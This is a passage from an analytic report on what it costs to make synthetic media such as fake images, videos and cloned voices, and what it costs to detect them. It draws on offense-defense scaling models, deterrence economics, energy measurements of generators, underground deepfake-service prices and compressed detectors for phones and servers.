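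Copies also make fakes cheaper to catch. A program can reduce each file to a short fingerprint and look it up in a list of known fakes, without a detector or a second review. In the example, suppose the 1,000 fakes are ten files with 100 copies each, and the detector flags every copy of nine of them. Reviewers then check nine fakes instead of 900. This cuts the review bill by only 8%, because most of it comes from authentic items. The larger gain is in the tenth file, which the detector always misses. Once a user reports one copy and a reviewer confirms it is fake, the platform can remove the other 99, though some people will already have seen them.

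Attackers can respond by changing each copy, but a good fingerprint survives recompression or a small crop. They may therefore have to make larger changes or generate a new version, which brings back the cost *g* that copying had saved. Conferences could also share fingerprints of submitted papers, which would stop repeated submissions of the same text, but somebody would still have to read it the first time.

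### When both sides spend more

Strategists often express the balance between attack and defense as a ratio. For example, an attacker might have to spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio assumes that $6 million would overcome a $2 million defense. They ask how the attacker's success changes when both sides spend more at the same ratio. The claim that fakes cost less than detection depends on a similar assumption about scale.

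One of their models concerns software flaws that nobody has yet discovered. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can use those that the defender missed, on average

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. As both sides spend more, the advantage shifts first toward the attacker and then toward the defender, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern. Small armies leave gaps where an attacker can concentrate troops, but a large enough army fills the whole front. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany attacked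 around it.

They give four conditions that together produce this pattern. They do not discuss synthetic media, but each combination of a generator and a channel, such as a particular voice model used on telephone calls, can represent one point on the front.

*Local defense superiority* means that an attack at a fully defended point almost always fails. Good detectors come close to this when they have trained on the generator that made the fakes, as in Aczel and colleagues' tests. The condition would fail for a generator whose output matched authentic media exactly. If 0.1% of items were fake, no detector could then be more accurate than a program that labels everything authentic, which is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fakes.

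*Gap exploitation* means that at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find weakly defended points. This clearly holds for synthetic media, since an attacker can pick the tool whose output the detector is worst at catching.

*Defensive saturation* is the most doubtful condition. It requires that a defender with enough money can cover every point. The software model has a fixed set of ten flaws, but developers keep releasing new generators, and anyone can modify an open one. Many channels also have no detector. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) argues that signed provenance does not reach the channels where the documented harm occurs, in response to the view that arms races favor generators and that defenders should switch to provenance. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender gains when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, and a defender who trains on the popular free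 generators is preparing for the tools that many attackers will use.

*Aggregative success* requires that the attacker achieves nothing overall if every local attack fails. This holds for fraud, because a blocked call brings in no money, but not for public trust. Gazis and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. This would remain possible even if every fake were caught.

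Media detection therefore meets the conditions only in part. A bank that controls its own call line and retrains its detector whenever a new voice model appears could plausibly reach the stage where more spending favors the defender. An open network with thousands of generators may stay at the earlier stage as long as new generators arrive faster than defenders can cover them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe a case where more spending on both sides always helps the attacker. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits 90% of the time, 10 out of 100 missiles get through. With 200 missiles and 200 interceptors, 20 get through. A ship can't fire an unlimited number of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way or hit friendly forces.

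Each fake needs its own check, as each missile does, but the defender already checks every upload, and almost all uploads are authentic. Doubling the number of fakes from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore barely changes the number of uploads, so a doubled budget pays for two checks of each one. If each check catches 90% of fakes and the checks' errors are independent, the number of fakes that get through falls from 100 to 20. If both checks miss the same fakes, it rises to 200, as with the missiles. False alarms are the counterpart to hitting friendly forces. If the platform flags an upload when either check does, and the errors are independent, false alarms almost double, from about 10,000 to 20,000. The software and invasion models leave out this kind of harm, so they make the defender's task look easier than it is for media.

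Other writers have questioned how much we can conclude from these models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that the defender's promised advantage matters only if companies invest in defense, since an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives deepfake disinformation as an example of an offensive advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. That is a fair description of the low-spending stage, but it doesn't show that the attacker's advantage lasts.

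*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that the balance matters most in a field near its performance ceiling, where a better-funded defender can no longer count on having superior models. Voice cloning could reach that ceiling early, because a voice that already convinces the listener has little room to improve. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single balance is worth defining, because the term can refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are. For synthetic media, these measures can move in opposite directions, because cheap generators may increase the number of attempts while callbacks reduce the loss from each.

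### When it is rational not to defend

A defense that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. Samsinger and colleagues studied adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier err. The usual protection is to train the classifier on such images, which in one well-known case reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, and running either version costs the same, they advise against the protection when

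share of inputs that attackers control ≤ Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

where Δacc is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs and Δrob is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. For that classifier the threshold is about 17%, and for another it is about 10%.

The same formula applies to a platform that automatically blocks whatever its detector flags. The detector lowers accuracy on authentic uploads by 1 percentage point and raises it on fakes by 90 points, so the threshold base rate is 1/91, or 1.1%. With a base rate of 0.1%, the platform should switch the detector off, because using it raises the number of mistakes per million uploads from 1,000, all of them missed fakes, to 10,090.

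The assumption that a missed fake and a wrongly blocked upload do equal harm is questionable. In this example, automatic blocking is worthwhile if the missed fake does more than about 11 times as much harm. A bank that loses $10,000 to a fraud and $50 to a delayed customer is far above that threshold, while a video site whose fakes are mostly harmless parodies may be below it.

The formula also takes the attackers' share as given. If fakes are rare because the detector discourages them, switching it off would make them more common. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let both sides adapt. Their attacker keeps the reward even if detected, but then incurs a penalty. This fits a publisher of fake news who earns advertising money before losing the account. The defender's false-alarm cost is weighted by (1 − *b*)/*b*, so it grows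 as attackers become rarer.

They find that the defender should usually pick the threshold at random. If the platform always investigated campaigns that earn more than $2,000, attackers would stop at $1,999. If losing the account costs $5,000 and campaigns can earn $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, each additional $1,000 should raise the chance of detection by 1,000/5,000, or 20 percentage points, in the range where the defender randomizes. This makes a larger campaign in that range no more attractive than a smaller one. In some equilibria, the defender sometimes flags nothing.

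A weak detector can even increase the number of attacks. In Cavusoglu and colleagues' model, the firm decides how often to investigate users, and a hacker who is caught pays a penalty. Suppose an investigation costs 2% of the damage it would avert if the user were a hacker, and a tenth of all users would attack if it paid. Without a detector, the two sides settle where 2% of users attack. If fewer did, the firm would stop investigating, and if more did, it would investigate everyone. Their equations then give these results for two detectors with a false positive rate of 1%:

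| | Share of users who attack |
|---|---|
| No detector | 2% |
| Detector that catches 90% of attacks | 0.02% |
| Detector that catches 55% of attacks | 4.3% |

The weaker detector backfires because it gives the firm less reason to investigate users who set off no alarm. A hacker has a 45% chance of setting off no alarm, so more hackers attack, until unflagged users are again worth investigating. The critical detection rate is the hacker's benefit divided by the expected penalty from an investigation. If the benefit is $100, the penalty is $200, and investigators recognize 80% of the hackers they examine, the critical rate is 100/160, or 62.5%.

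*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* confirms that a detector has positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, and attributes that value to deterrence rather than to the extra intrusions caught. It also finds that a firm is never worse off with a detector that it configures optimally. In practice, this could mean lowering the threshold until the detection rate exceeds the critical value and accepting more false alarms. This doesn't work when attackers are anonymous and keep what they gain before detection, because they face no penalty and no detection rate can deter them. The detector can then only help the defender decide which items to investigate.

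## Measurements: what it costs to make synthetic media

The example of a million uploads was based on a generator that needs 2 seconds on one chip per image. Measured times range from about half a second for a small image to half an hour for a five-second video clip, so how much an attacker spends on computing depends heavily on the medium and the settings.

Researchers usually measure generation by the energy it uses, in joules (J) or watt-hours (Wh), where 1 Wh is 3,600 J. A chip at full load draws nearly constant power, so energy is easy to convert into time. The H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, draws about 700 watts, so 1 Wh corresponds to about 5 GPU-seconds.

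### Images

Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, ran four open image generators on an A100. They sent prompts one at a time, sampled the chip's power draw every second and subtracted the idle draw. The largest of the four was Qwen-Image, with 20 billion adjustable numbers:

| Image size | Steps | Guidance | Energy per image | Approximate chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
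| 256 × 256 | 10 | No | 183 J | 0.5 s |
| 512 × 512 | 20 | No | 805 J | 2 s |
| 1024 × 1024 | 20 | Yes | 5,250 J | 13 s |
| 1024 × 1024 | 50 | Yes | 12,900 J | 32 s |

The last column assumes a power draw of 400 watts. Small images may take somewhat longer because they don't fully use the chip. At $2 an hour, the most expensive image costs just under 2 cents and the cheapest about 0.03 cents. The earlier assumption of 2 seconds therefore fits a medium-sized image made without guidance, and a forger who wants a sharp, full-size picture may need 16 times as long.

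Energy rose almost in proportion to the number of FLOPs. Denoising accounted for more than 90% of the FLOPs even at 10 steps, so halving the steps nearly halves the energy. Energy use also depends on the model. Stable Diffusion 2, an older generator with 865 million parameters, needed 1,310 J for an image at the settings in the last row, about a tenth as much as Qwen-Image. But smaller models don't always use less energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28.

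### Why longer and sharper video costs so much

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, counted the FLOPs in each part of WAN2.1-T2V-1.3B, a popular open video generator. The program compresses the video before denoising it, so that each token covers roughly a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. For *T* frames of *H* by *W* pixels, the number of tokens is

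ℓ = (1 + *T*/4) × (*H*/16) × (*W*/16)

An 81-frame clip at 720 by 1280 pixels, which lasts just over five seconds, has about 76,500 tokens. A 1024 by 1024 image in Qwen-Image has about 4,100.

The network has *N* = 32 layers and describes each token with *d* = 2,048 numbers. The prompt adds *m* = 512 tokens of text. For that clip, the formulas give these figures for one pass through the network:

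| Work in one pass | Formula | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing every video token with every other | 4*N*ℓ²*d* | 1.53 × 10¹⁵ | 84% |
| Other parts of the same attention layers | 8*N*ℓ*d*² | 0.08 × 10¹⁵ | 4% |
| Processing each token separately | 16*N*ℓ*d*² | 0.16 × 10¹⁵ | 9% |
| Relating the video to the prompt | 4*N*(ℓ*d*² + *md*² + ℓ*md*) | 0.05 × 10¹⁵ | 3% |
| Total | | 1.83 × 10¹⁵ | 100% |

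With 50 steps and two passes per step for guidance, generating the clip takes 100 passes, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Encoding the prompt and decoding the finished video add little computation.

Only the first row contains ℓ², but it accounts for most of the computation. A clip with twice as many frames has about twice as many tokens, which multiplies the first row by four and the others by about two, so the total rises 3.7-fold. Computation therefore grows almost with the square of both the clip's length and the number of pixels per frame. Doubling both the height and the width quadruples the pixels and multiplies the computation by about 14.

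The H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOPs per second at the precision used. By fitting to their own measurements, Delavande and colleagues estimated that the generator sustains 45.6% of that. At that rate the clip should take 406 seconds, and they measured 410, though the fitting makes this match less impressive. The formulas' predictions of running time were off by an average of 14% across different resolutions, 10.5% across different lengths and 1.9% across different numbers of steps.

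### Measured video clips

Delavande and colleagues then timed seven open generators at their default settings, using 50 prompts for each. The rental costs below apply the market rates that Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, collected for chips of the H100 class, $0.0006 to $0.0022 per GPU-second:

| Generator | Clip | Steps | Time on one H100 | GPU energy | Rental cost |
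|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 1.6 s, 512 × 512 | 4 | 0.7 s | 0.1 Wh | Under $0.01 |
| LTX-Video | 5 s, 704 × 512 | 40 | 9.7 s | 3.2 Wh | $0.01–0.02 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 6 s, 720 × 480 | 50 | 51 s | 8.3 Wh | $0.03–0.11 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 6 s, 720 × 480 | 50 | 124 s | 21.6 Wh | $0.07–0.27 |
| Mochi 1 | 2.8 s, 848 × 480 | 64 | 263 s | 44.7 Wh | $0.16–0.58 |
| WAN2.1 1.3B | 5.4 s, 1280 × 720 | 50 | 410 s | 78.8 Wh | $0.25–0.90 |
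| WAN2.1 14B | 5.4 s, 1280 × 720 | 50 | 1,875 s | 359.7 Wh | $1.13–4.13 |

Delavande and colleagues didn't assess quality, so the table doesn't show which clips would deceive anyone. They also ran the public code without all the available shortcuts. WAN's developers report speedups of up to 1.62 times from reusing intermediate results and about 1.27 times from storing numbers in fewer bits. If these speedups multiply, the last two times in the table would fall by about half.

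Chung and colleagues measured the energy use of video generators running on software meant for commercial use, and picked the settings, such as the number of clips generated together, that used the least energy. On the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, a video took between 26 kJ and 1.16 MJ, or 7 to 322 Wh. Images took one to two orders of magnitude less. HunyuanVideo, which made 129 frames at 720p, used the most energy, four times as much as the 14-billion-parameter version of WAN2.1, which ran at only 832 by 480 pixels. The WAN2.1 clip therefore took about 80 Wh, while Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh for the same model at 1280 by 720. The larger frame has 2.3 times as many pixels, so if energy grows with nearly the square of the pixel count (2.3 squared is 5.3), that could explain most of the gap, although the chips and software also differed.

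An energy figure for "a five-second AI video" means little without such details. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of environmental studies, repeats a figure of 3.4 MJ from the press for a five-second CogVideoX clip. That is more than 40 times what Delavande and colleagues measured for CogVideoX-5B, and three times the highest value in Chung and colleagues' study.

### How many videos, and what an average one costs

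Coignion and colleagues wanted to know how much electricity the whole text-to-video industry uses, and had to estimate the number of videos first. They crawled the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video service, for 54 days in early 2026 and recorded 3.3 million videos. They also checked the running counter on the homepage of HeyGen, another video service, about every five minutes for 90 days. For six more services they converted the companies' own statements into yearly rates:

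| Service | Evidence | Videos per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Crawl of public videos | 22 million |
| HeyGen | Homepage counter | 111 million |
| Vidu | Company statement | 267 million |
| Kling | Company statement | 360 million |
| MiniMax | Company statement | 430 million |
| Higgsfield | Company statement | 560 million |
| Veo in Flow (Google) | Company statement | 660 million |
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | Company statement | 3.8 billion |
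| Total | | 6.2 billion |

The upper end of the range is 9.5 billion, to allow for services with unclear or missing figures. For example, it includes an extra billion videos for ByteDance, estimated by analogy with its competitors.

Only about 2% of the video total was measured directly, and about 60% comes from Grok Imagine. xAI reported 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, which Coignion and colleagues divided by four because each prompt produced about four variations. Without that division, Grok Imagine would account for 15 billion clips a year. The total may count some videos twice because Higgsfield and HeyGen resell other companies' models. OpenAI closed Sora shortly after the crawl.

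The middle of the estimated range is about 20 million generated videos a day, roughly as many as people upload to YouTube. But the generated clips average 6.5 seconds, so they contain only about 1% as much footage. The estimate leaves out talking-head avatars and edits of real footage, which include most of the face swaps and altered lip movements that a fraudster would use, so it can't be used as a base rate for fakes on any platform.

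Coignion and colleagues estimate that the average video takes 24.4 Wh of GPU energy. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, by applying Delavande and colleagues' formula for running time to the mix of clips on Sora, where 76% lasted five seconds and 80% had a resolution of 480p. They then multiplied the result by 0.279 because commercial services run more efficiently than research code.

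That factor depends on a single calibration clip, eight seconds long at 720p. The formula predicts 366 Wh for it, whereas Jegham and colleagues estimated 102.1 Wh for Seedance 1.5, a commercial model from ByteDance. The lower figure corresponds to about 525 GPU-seconds on an H100, which would cost $0.3 to $1.2 to rent. One service that discloses its costs charges between $0.072 and $1.50 for clips of five to eight seconds, so the estimate is at least plausible. The average video is shorter and has a lower resolution, and its 125 GPU-seconds would cost $0.08 to $0.28.

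A different calibration model would change the average considerably. It would be about 7 Wh if every service were as efficient as Jegham and colleagues estimate Google's Veo 3 to be, and about 114 Wh using their figure for HunyuanVideo-1.5.

Dividing the industry's total electricity use by the number of videos gives about 100 Wh per video, four times the GPU energy for generation alone. The difference comes from idle chips, the rest of the server, cooling, storage and training. Training accounts for a third of the electricity, though developers of closed models don't disclose how much their training uses.

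Better technology won't necessarily reduce the energy used to make the average video. In Coignion and colleagues' main scenario, energy per video rises to 214 Wh by 2030 because people ask for longer and sharper clips. If length and resolution stay at 2026 levels, it falls to 10.2 Wh. The lower figure is probably closer to what a fraudster would use, since a fake that already convinces its target doesn't need higher resolution. Both figures assume a rate of technical progress that Coignion and colleagues chose.

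### Retail prices and public weights

Commercial services charge much more than it costs to rent the chips. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) lists Veo 3.1 at $0.40 per second in July 2026, or $3.20 for an eight-second clip at 720p. The November prices in *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) work out to about $1.29 for an eight-second clip from Omni 1.1 on Google's cloud service, and $5.44 to $7.74 for one from Seedance 2.5, depending on the seller. Jegham and colleagues estimated that a Veo 3.1 clip uses 39.5 Wh, which would correspond to $0.12 to $0.45 of time on rented H100s. Veo's retail price is between 7 and 26 times as high, but it also has to cover idle capacity, staff, training and any profit.

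An attacker can avoid most of this markup by using a model whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers that a network learns during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on rented chips or their own computer. The developer has already paid for the training. Training one commercial model, Seaweed-7B, took 665,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million to $5.3 million at the rental rates above. Preliminary and failed runs add to this cost, and Coignion and colleagues take three times the final run's energy as the most likely figure for the energy those runs use.

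Someone who makes 1,000 clips with the larger WAN2.1 model pays about $1,100 to $4,100 for rented H100s and nothing toward the model's training. A high training cost therefore keeps attackers from building their own generator but not from using one. It may still restrict them indirectly, because only organizations that can afford to train a model can decide whether to publish it. A company can refuse requests or close accounts while it keeps the weights private, but once it publishes them, it has no such control over downloaded copies.

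Owning the hardware reduces the marginal cost further. Generating the smaller WAN2.1 clip takes about 90 Wh, including the processor and memory, or 1.4 cents of electricity at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home computer would be slower than an H100 and might use more energy, but even ten times as much energy would cost only 14 cents. Public weights also help defenders, who can generate training examples for their detectors without paying to develop the generator.

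### Cloned voices and live face swaps

The energy studies above measured text-to-image and text-to-video models. None of them timed voice cloning or face swaps, which are more common in fraud. An upper limit is still easy to calculate, since voice cloning and face animation can both run on consumer hardware.

A program used in a live call must produce each second of output in a second or less. If one graphics card does the work, a ten-minute call takes at most 600 seconds of its time. At an assumed 300 watts, the card uses 50 Wh, which costs less than a cent. A voice alone probably needs less, because audio contains far less data than video. The smaller WAN2.1 model would produce about eight seconds of video in the same 600 seconds on an H100, if its time per clip stayed the same.

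The limit leaves out the card's purchase price, the preparation of the voice or face, and failed attempts. It also leaves out labor, which is likely to cost more than the electricity. Group-IB, a cybersecurity firm in Singapore, found scam call centers that combine synthetic voices with AI coaching but still rely on people for the critical stages. The firm describes live deepfakes as an emerging niche where sellers recruit "AI video actors" to appear on calls. If an actor earned $5 an hour, ten minutes of work would cost 83 cents, over 100 times as much as the electricity.

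### What sellers ask criminals to pay

Many attackers buy a finished fake or rent a ready-made tool. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) examines this market, and Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports its prices. Kaspersky (2025), another security company, collected advertisements from Russian- and English-language underground sites:

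| Offer | Asking price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video | From $50 | Kaspersky |
| Fake voice message | From $30 | Kaspersky |
| Deepfake image service | $10–50 | Biometric Update |
| Ready-made synthetic identity | Up to $15 | Biometric Update |
| Voice-cloning subscription | Under $10 a month | Biometric Update |
| Rented face-swap software | $1,000–10,000 | Biometric Update |

Kaspersky announced in a headline that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper. Its earlier research had found prices of $300 to $20,000 per minute, and 400 is that old maximum divided by the new minimum of $50. Comparing the two minimums gives a sixfold drop. Even that may be wrong, because the old prices were per minute and Kaspersky doesn't give a length for the $50 video. It says the new prices rise with length and complexity but not how far, so nobody can calculate the change in a typical price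 from these figures.

The advertisements also show only what sellers ask. Kaspersky warns that many are probably scams on the buyers, and a seller who never delivers can advertise any price. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* describes a similar case, a single post that offered several criminal language models with nearly identical abilities and disappeared after a week. TechRadar's *Weaponized AI could be the biggest security threat facing your business* gives the same $1,000 to $10,000 for real-time deepfake platforms, but it takes the figure from Group-IB and so doesn't make it more certain.

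If the offers are genuine, most of the price is for something other than computing. The $50 starting price for a video is about what Seedance 2.5 costs per minute at retail, and many times the chip cost of a short clip from an open model. A single $30 voice message costs more than three months of the cheapest voice-cloning subscriptions. The seller may be charging for skill, anonymity or work that a legitimate service would refuse. Group-IB has found vendors who sell criminal AI tools the way ordinary software companies sell their products, with price tiers, subscriptions and customer support. Renting suits an attacker with many targets, because face-swap software that costs $10,000 adds $1,000 to each of ten attempts but only $1 to each of 10,000.

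These cost differences change how much detection is needed to deter an attacker. In the earlier mass campaign, where each attempt cost $50 and earned an average of $100, detecting 50% of attempts was enough. If an attacker with an open model and a cheap way to reach victims pays a total of $5 per attempt, the defender has to detect 95%. Below $5, cheaper computing makes little difference. Cutting the total to $4 raises the required detection rate by only one percentage point, whereas adding $20 for a new phone number or account lowers it by 20 points.

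## Measurements: what it costs to check media on phones and servers

Generating an eight-second fake video costs about $0.30 to $1.20 in chip time. A server can check a clip of that length for a third of a cent or less, so a defender can usually afford a single check.

Phones are much slower. The DefakeQ paper, by Li and colleagues, describes a detector with 28 million parameters that takes 350 milliseconds per frame on a high-end phone chip. That is about three frames a second, while a video call typically shows 25 or 30.

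### Four ways to shrink a detector

Quantization stores each of the network's weights in *k* bits instead of the usual 32. The program divides the weight by a step size *s*, rounds the result and adds an offset *z*:

stored integer = round(weight / *s*) + *z*

recovered weight = *s* × (stored integer − *z*)

Four bits allow only 16 integers. If *s* is 0.1 and *z* is 8, the recovered weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so weights of 0.28 and 0.32 both become 0.3. With 8 bits, the same range has 256 values, and the two weights remain different. A network that distinguishes dogs from cars rarely depends on such a small difference, but a deepfake detector might, because it looks for faint traces.

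Pruning removes the weights or neurons that contribute least, usually followed by a little more training. Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the answers of a large "teacher". Truncation keeps only the first layers of a network. These methods can also make a detector miss traces of forgery. A pruning program scores a weight as unimportant if it matters only for rare flaws, and a student can match its teacher on the training images without learning to detect those flaws.

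In *A Brief Review for Compression and Transfer Learning Techniques in DeepFake Detection*, Karathanasis, Violos and colleagues (2025) tried pruning, distillation and quantization on a small image detector with 4.5 million parameters. When the training and test fakes came from the same generators, pruned and distilled versions with 90% fewer parameters were about as accurate as the original, and some distilled versions were more accurate than the model they were distilled from. Accuracy dropped when they trained detectors on faces from one GAN and tested them on faces from other generators, especially generators that worked very differently from that GAN.

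Compression did not cause that drop, because the uncompressed detector did about as badly. It had learned little that applied to other generators, so there was little for compression to remove. Karathanasis and colleagues also warn that quantization doesn't always save time. Their quantized models could not use a GPU, although they could still be useful on a phone's CPU.

### DefakeQ on a phone

A detector that works on unfamiliar fakes can lose more accuracy when compressed. Li and colleagues compressed eleven networks trained on one collection of face forgeries and tested them on other collections.

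DefakeQ starts by running 256 sample images through the detector and giving each layer an importance score. The score is the average, over all the weights in the layer, of the weight's absolute size times the strength of the signal that usually reaches it. The program then picks a number of bits *b* for each layer to minimize

the sum over all layers of score × 2^(−*b*)

while keeping the average number of bits per weight below a limit. Each additional bit halves a layer's assumed rounding error, so if two layers are the same size and one has four times the score, it should get two more bits. Li and colleagues give 8 bits for important layers and 4 for the rest as examples. Most of their finished files are so small that the average must be about 3 bits, so some layers probably get fewer than 4.

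The last stage corrects some of the error that quantization causes inside each layer. The program copies the quantized network and restores a few randomly chosen channels, the parallel signals that a layer passes on, to full precision. It then adjusts the weights to bring the outputs of both the quantized network and this copy closer to the original's, with growing emphasis on the copy. The program picks new random channels during training, which works better than restoring the same ones each time.

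For one large network, Swin-Base, the results on an unfamiliar collection of face forgeries were these:

| Version of the detector | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 335 MB | 0.865 |
| Distillation | 230 MB | 0.490 |
| Pruning | 134 MB | 0.591 |
| General-purpose quantization | 27 MB | 0.609 |
| DefakeQ | 32 MB | 0.771 |

Both parts of the method raised the AUC on the same test. Plain quantization reached 0.519, choosing the number of bits for each layer increased that to 0.600, and adding the repair stage increased it to 0.771.

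The comparison probably exaggerates DefakeQ's lead. On another collection, one of the rival methods scored as low as 0.37, so it usually ranked authentic images as more suspicious than fakes, which lost precision alone doesn't explain. The poor result for distillation also contrasts with Karathanasis and colleagues' success with it, though they used a much smaller network and a different test.

DefakeQ's accuracy losses are clearer. The abstract reports that the detectors keep up to 90% of their original accuracy, while the introduction puts it at over 90%. Li and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean AUC, and their results tables show that the detectors keep between 87% and 93% of it, apart from two entries that look like misprints.

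These percentages make the method look better than it is, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Compression lowered Swin-Base's AUC from 0.865 to 0.771, so it lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The loss is larger at a low false positive rate. If the scores for real and fake media follow bell curves of equal width, the original model would catch about 22% of these fakes at a false positive rate of 1%, and the compressed version about 10%.

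Speed and battery life are less of a problem. On an Android phone, DefakeQ averaged 25 milliseconds per frame and drew 87 milliwatts. Li and colleagues also mention times of about 35 milliseconds, with a maximum of 50, without naming the phone or the detector. Even 50 milliseconds per frame would allow 20 frames a second. At 87 milliwatts, an hour-long call would use less than 1% of a 15 Wh phone battery.

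### Audio in a browser

Journalists often can't send a recording to an online detection service without exposing a source. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (Pascu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chrome plug-in that checks the file on the user's own computer.

It uses the first layers of Wav2Vec2, a network that learned to represent speech by filling in hidden parts of recordings. Pascu and colleagues took the output of each of its 24 layers in turn, trained a simple linear classifier on it with one collection of real and fake speech, and tested the result on six other collections. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent:

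| Layers kept | Average equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% |
| 4 | 23.4% |
| 7 | 8.4% |
| 14 | 14.7% |
| 21 | 8.8% |
| 24 (full network) | 16.9% |

Discarding 17 of the 24 layers halved the error. Pascu and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the lower and middle layers preserve the fine distortions of synthetic speech. The last layers may mainly encode the words and lose these distortions.

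Truncation also made the plug-in possible. The full network takes about nine seconds to check five seconds of audio on a single processor core, which is too slow for a live recording, and it exceeds Chrome's 2 GB storage limit for extensions. The truncated version checks the same audio in 3.4 seconds on a fast desktop processor and 4.2 seconds on a common laptop processor, using 1 GB of working memory.

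The 8.4% error is somewhat optimistic because Pascu and colleagues picked the seventh layer by its results on the same six collections. The layers on either side of it have errors of 10.4% and 11.6%. The error also ranges from 3.4% on one collection to 17.2% on another. The plug-in examines only the first five seconds of a file, so it would miss a cloned voice that begins later.

With an error rate of 8.4%, the plug-in is much more useful to a journalist than to a platform. If half of the recordings that a journalist finds suspicious are fake, about 92% of the plug-in's flags are correct. If a platform screened every recording and 1 in 100 were fake, only about 10% of the flags would be correct.

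### A light detector as a filter

Truncation doesn't always help. *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies videos in which a generator makes a person's whole body follow someone else's movements. The generator has to fill in whatever the moving body uncovers and often leaves traces there, so the paper's detector, MoDA, combines the ordinary picture with a filtered version that brings out fine detail.

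They designed the full detector for platforms and a lighter one for phones. The lighter one keeps only the first three stages of the two networks that process the pictures, and drops the parts that align the two versions and focus on suspicious regions:

| | AUC | False positive rate | Memory | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MoDA | 0.969 | 2.3% | 1.6 GB | 7.6 ms |
| Light MoDA | 0.756 | 6.7% | 164 MB | 2.0 ms |

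Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on an RTX 6000 Ada, a powerful workstation graphics card, so the 2.0-millisecond time doesn't show how fast the light version would run on a phone.

They suggest using it as a first filter. By the cascade formula, if both versions run on the same card and nearly all uploads are authentic, the average cost per frame is

2.0 + 0.067 × 7.6 ≈ 2.5 ms

This is a third of what the full detector needs, but the filter would let many fakes through. Liu and colleagues don't give the light version's true positive rate, though its AUC and false positive rate together imply a maximum of 81%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the true positive rate is only about 30%, and about 70% of the fakes would never reach the full detector.

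A lower threshold on the light version would catch more fakes but remove most of the time savings. To send 90% of fakes to the full detector, the light version would also have to flag about 62% of authentic frames, under the same assumption about the scores. The cascade would then take 6.7 milliseconds per frame, only 12% less than running the full detector on every frame. The full detector is already fast, so a filter in front of it is worthwhile only if it clears most authentic videos without missing the fakes.

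If users' phones ran the light version, the platform would pay only for the second check. But the light version would have to run on the recipient's phone, because someone who sends a fake could skip or alter a check on their own device.

### Image detectors on servers

Data centers can run large detectors, so the computing per check varies much more there. *FIND* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector of the same name with two that reconstruct the image, DIRE and LaRE². DIRE adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model over many steps. LaRE² does this in a single step on a compressed version of the image. The FIND detector is an ordinary classifier that runs once, without reconstructing the image.

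FIND depends on a trick in training. Its developers add random noise to authentic photographs and label the noisy copies as synthetic. The copies show the same scenes as the originals, so the classifier can't separate them by content and has to learn from their fine statistical structure. They argue that noise makes this structure simpler and more like that of generated images. The table uses the earlier rental price of $2 an hour:

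| Detector | Time per image | Computing cost of a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| FIND | 0.4 ms | $0.22 |
| LaRE² | 50.4 ms | $28 |
| DIRE | 151.9 ms | $84 |

FIND's time works out to 2,500 images a second, which probably requires processing many images at once. Checking a single image during a live call could take longer.

Using more computation for each check doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. FIND was more accurate than the slower methods on its developers' main benchmark. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that a reconstruction detector depends on the diffusion model it uses and may fail on images from a different one. DIRE did no better than chance on Liu and colleagues' whole-body fakes, though they didn't retrain it for the task.

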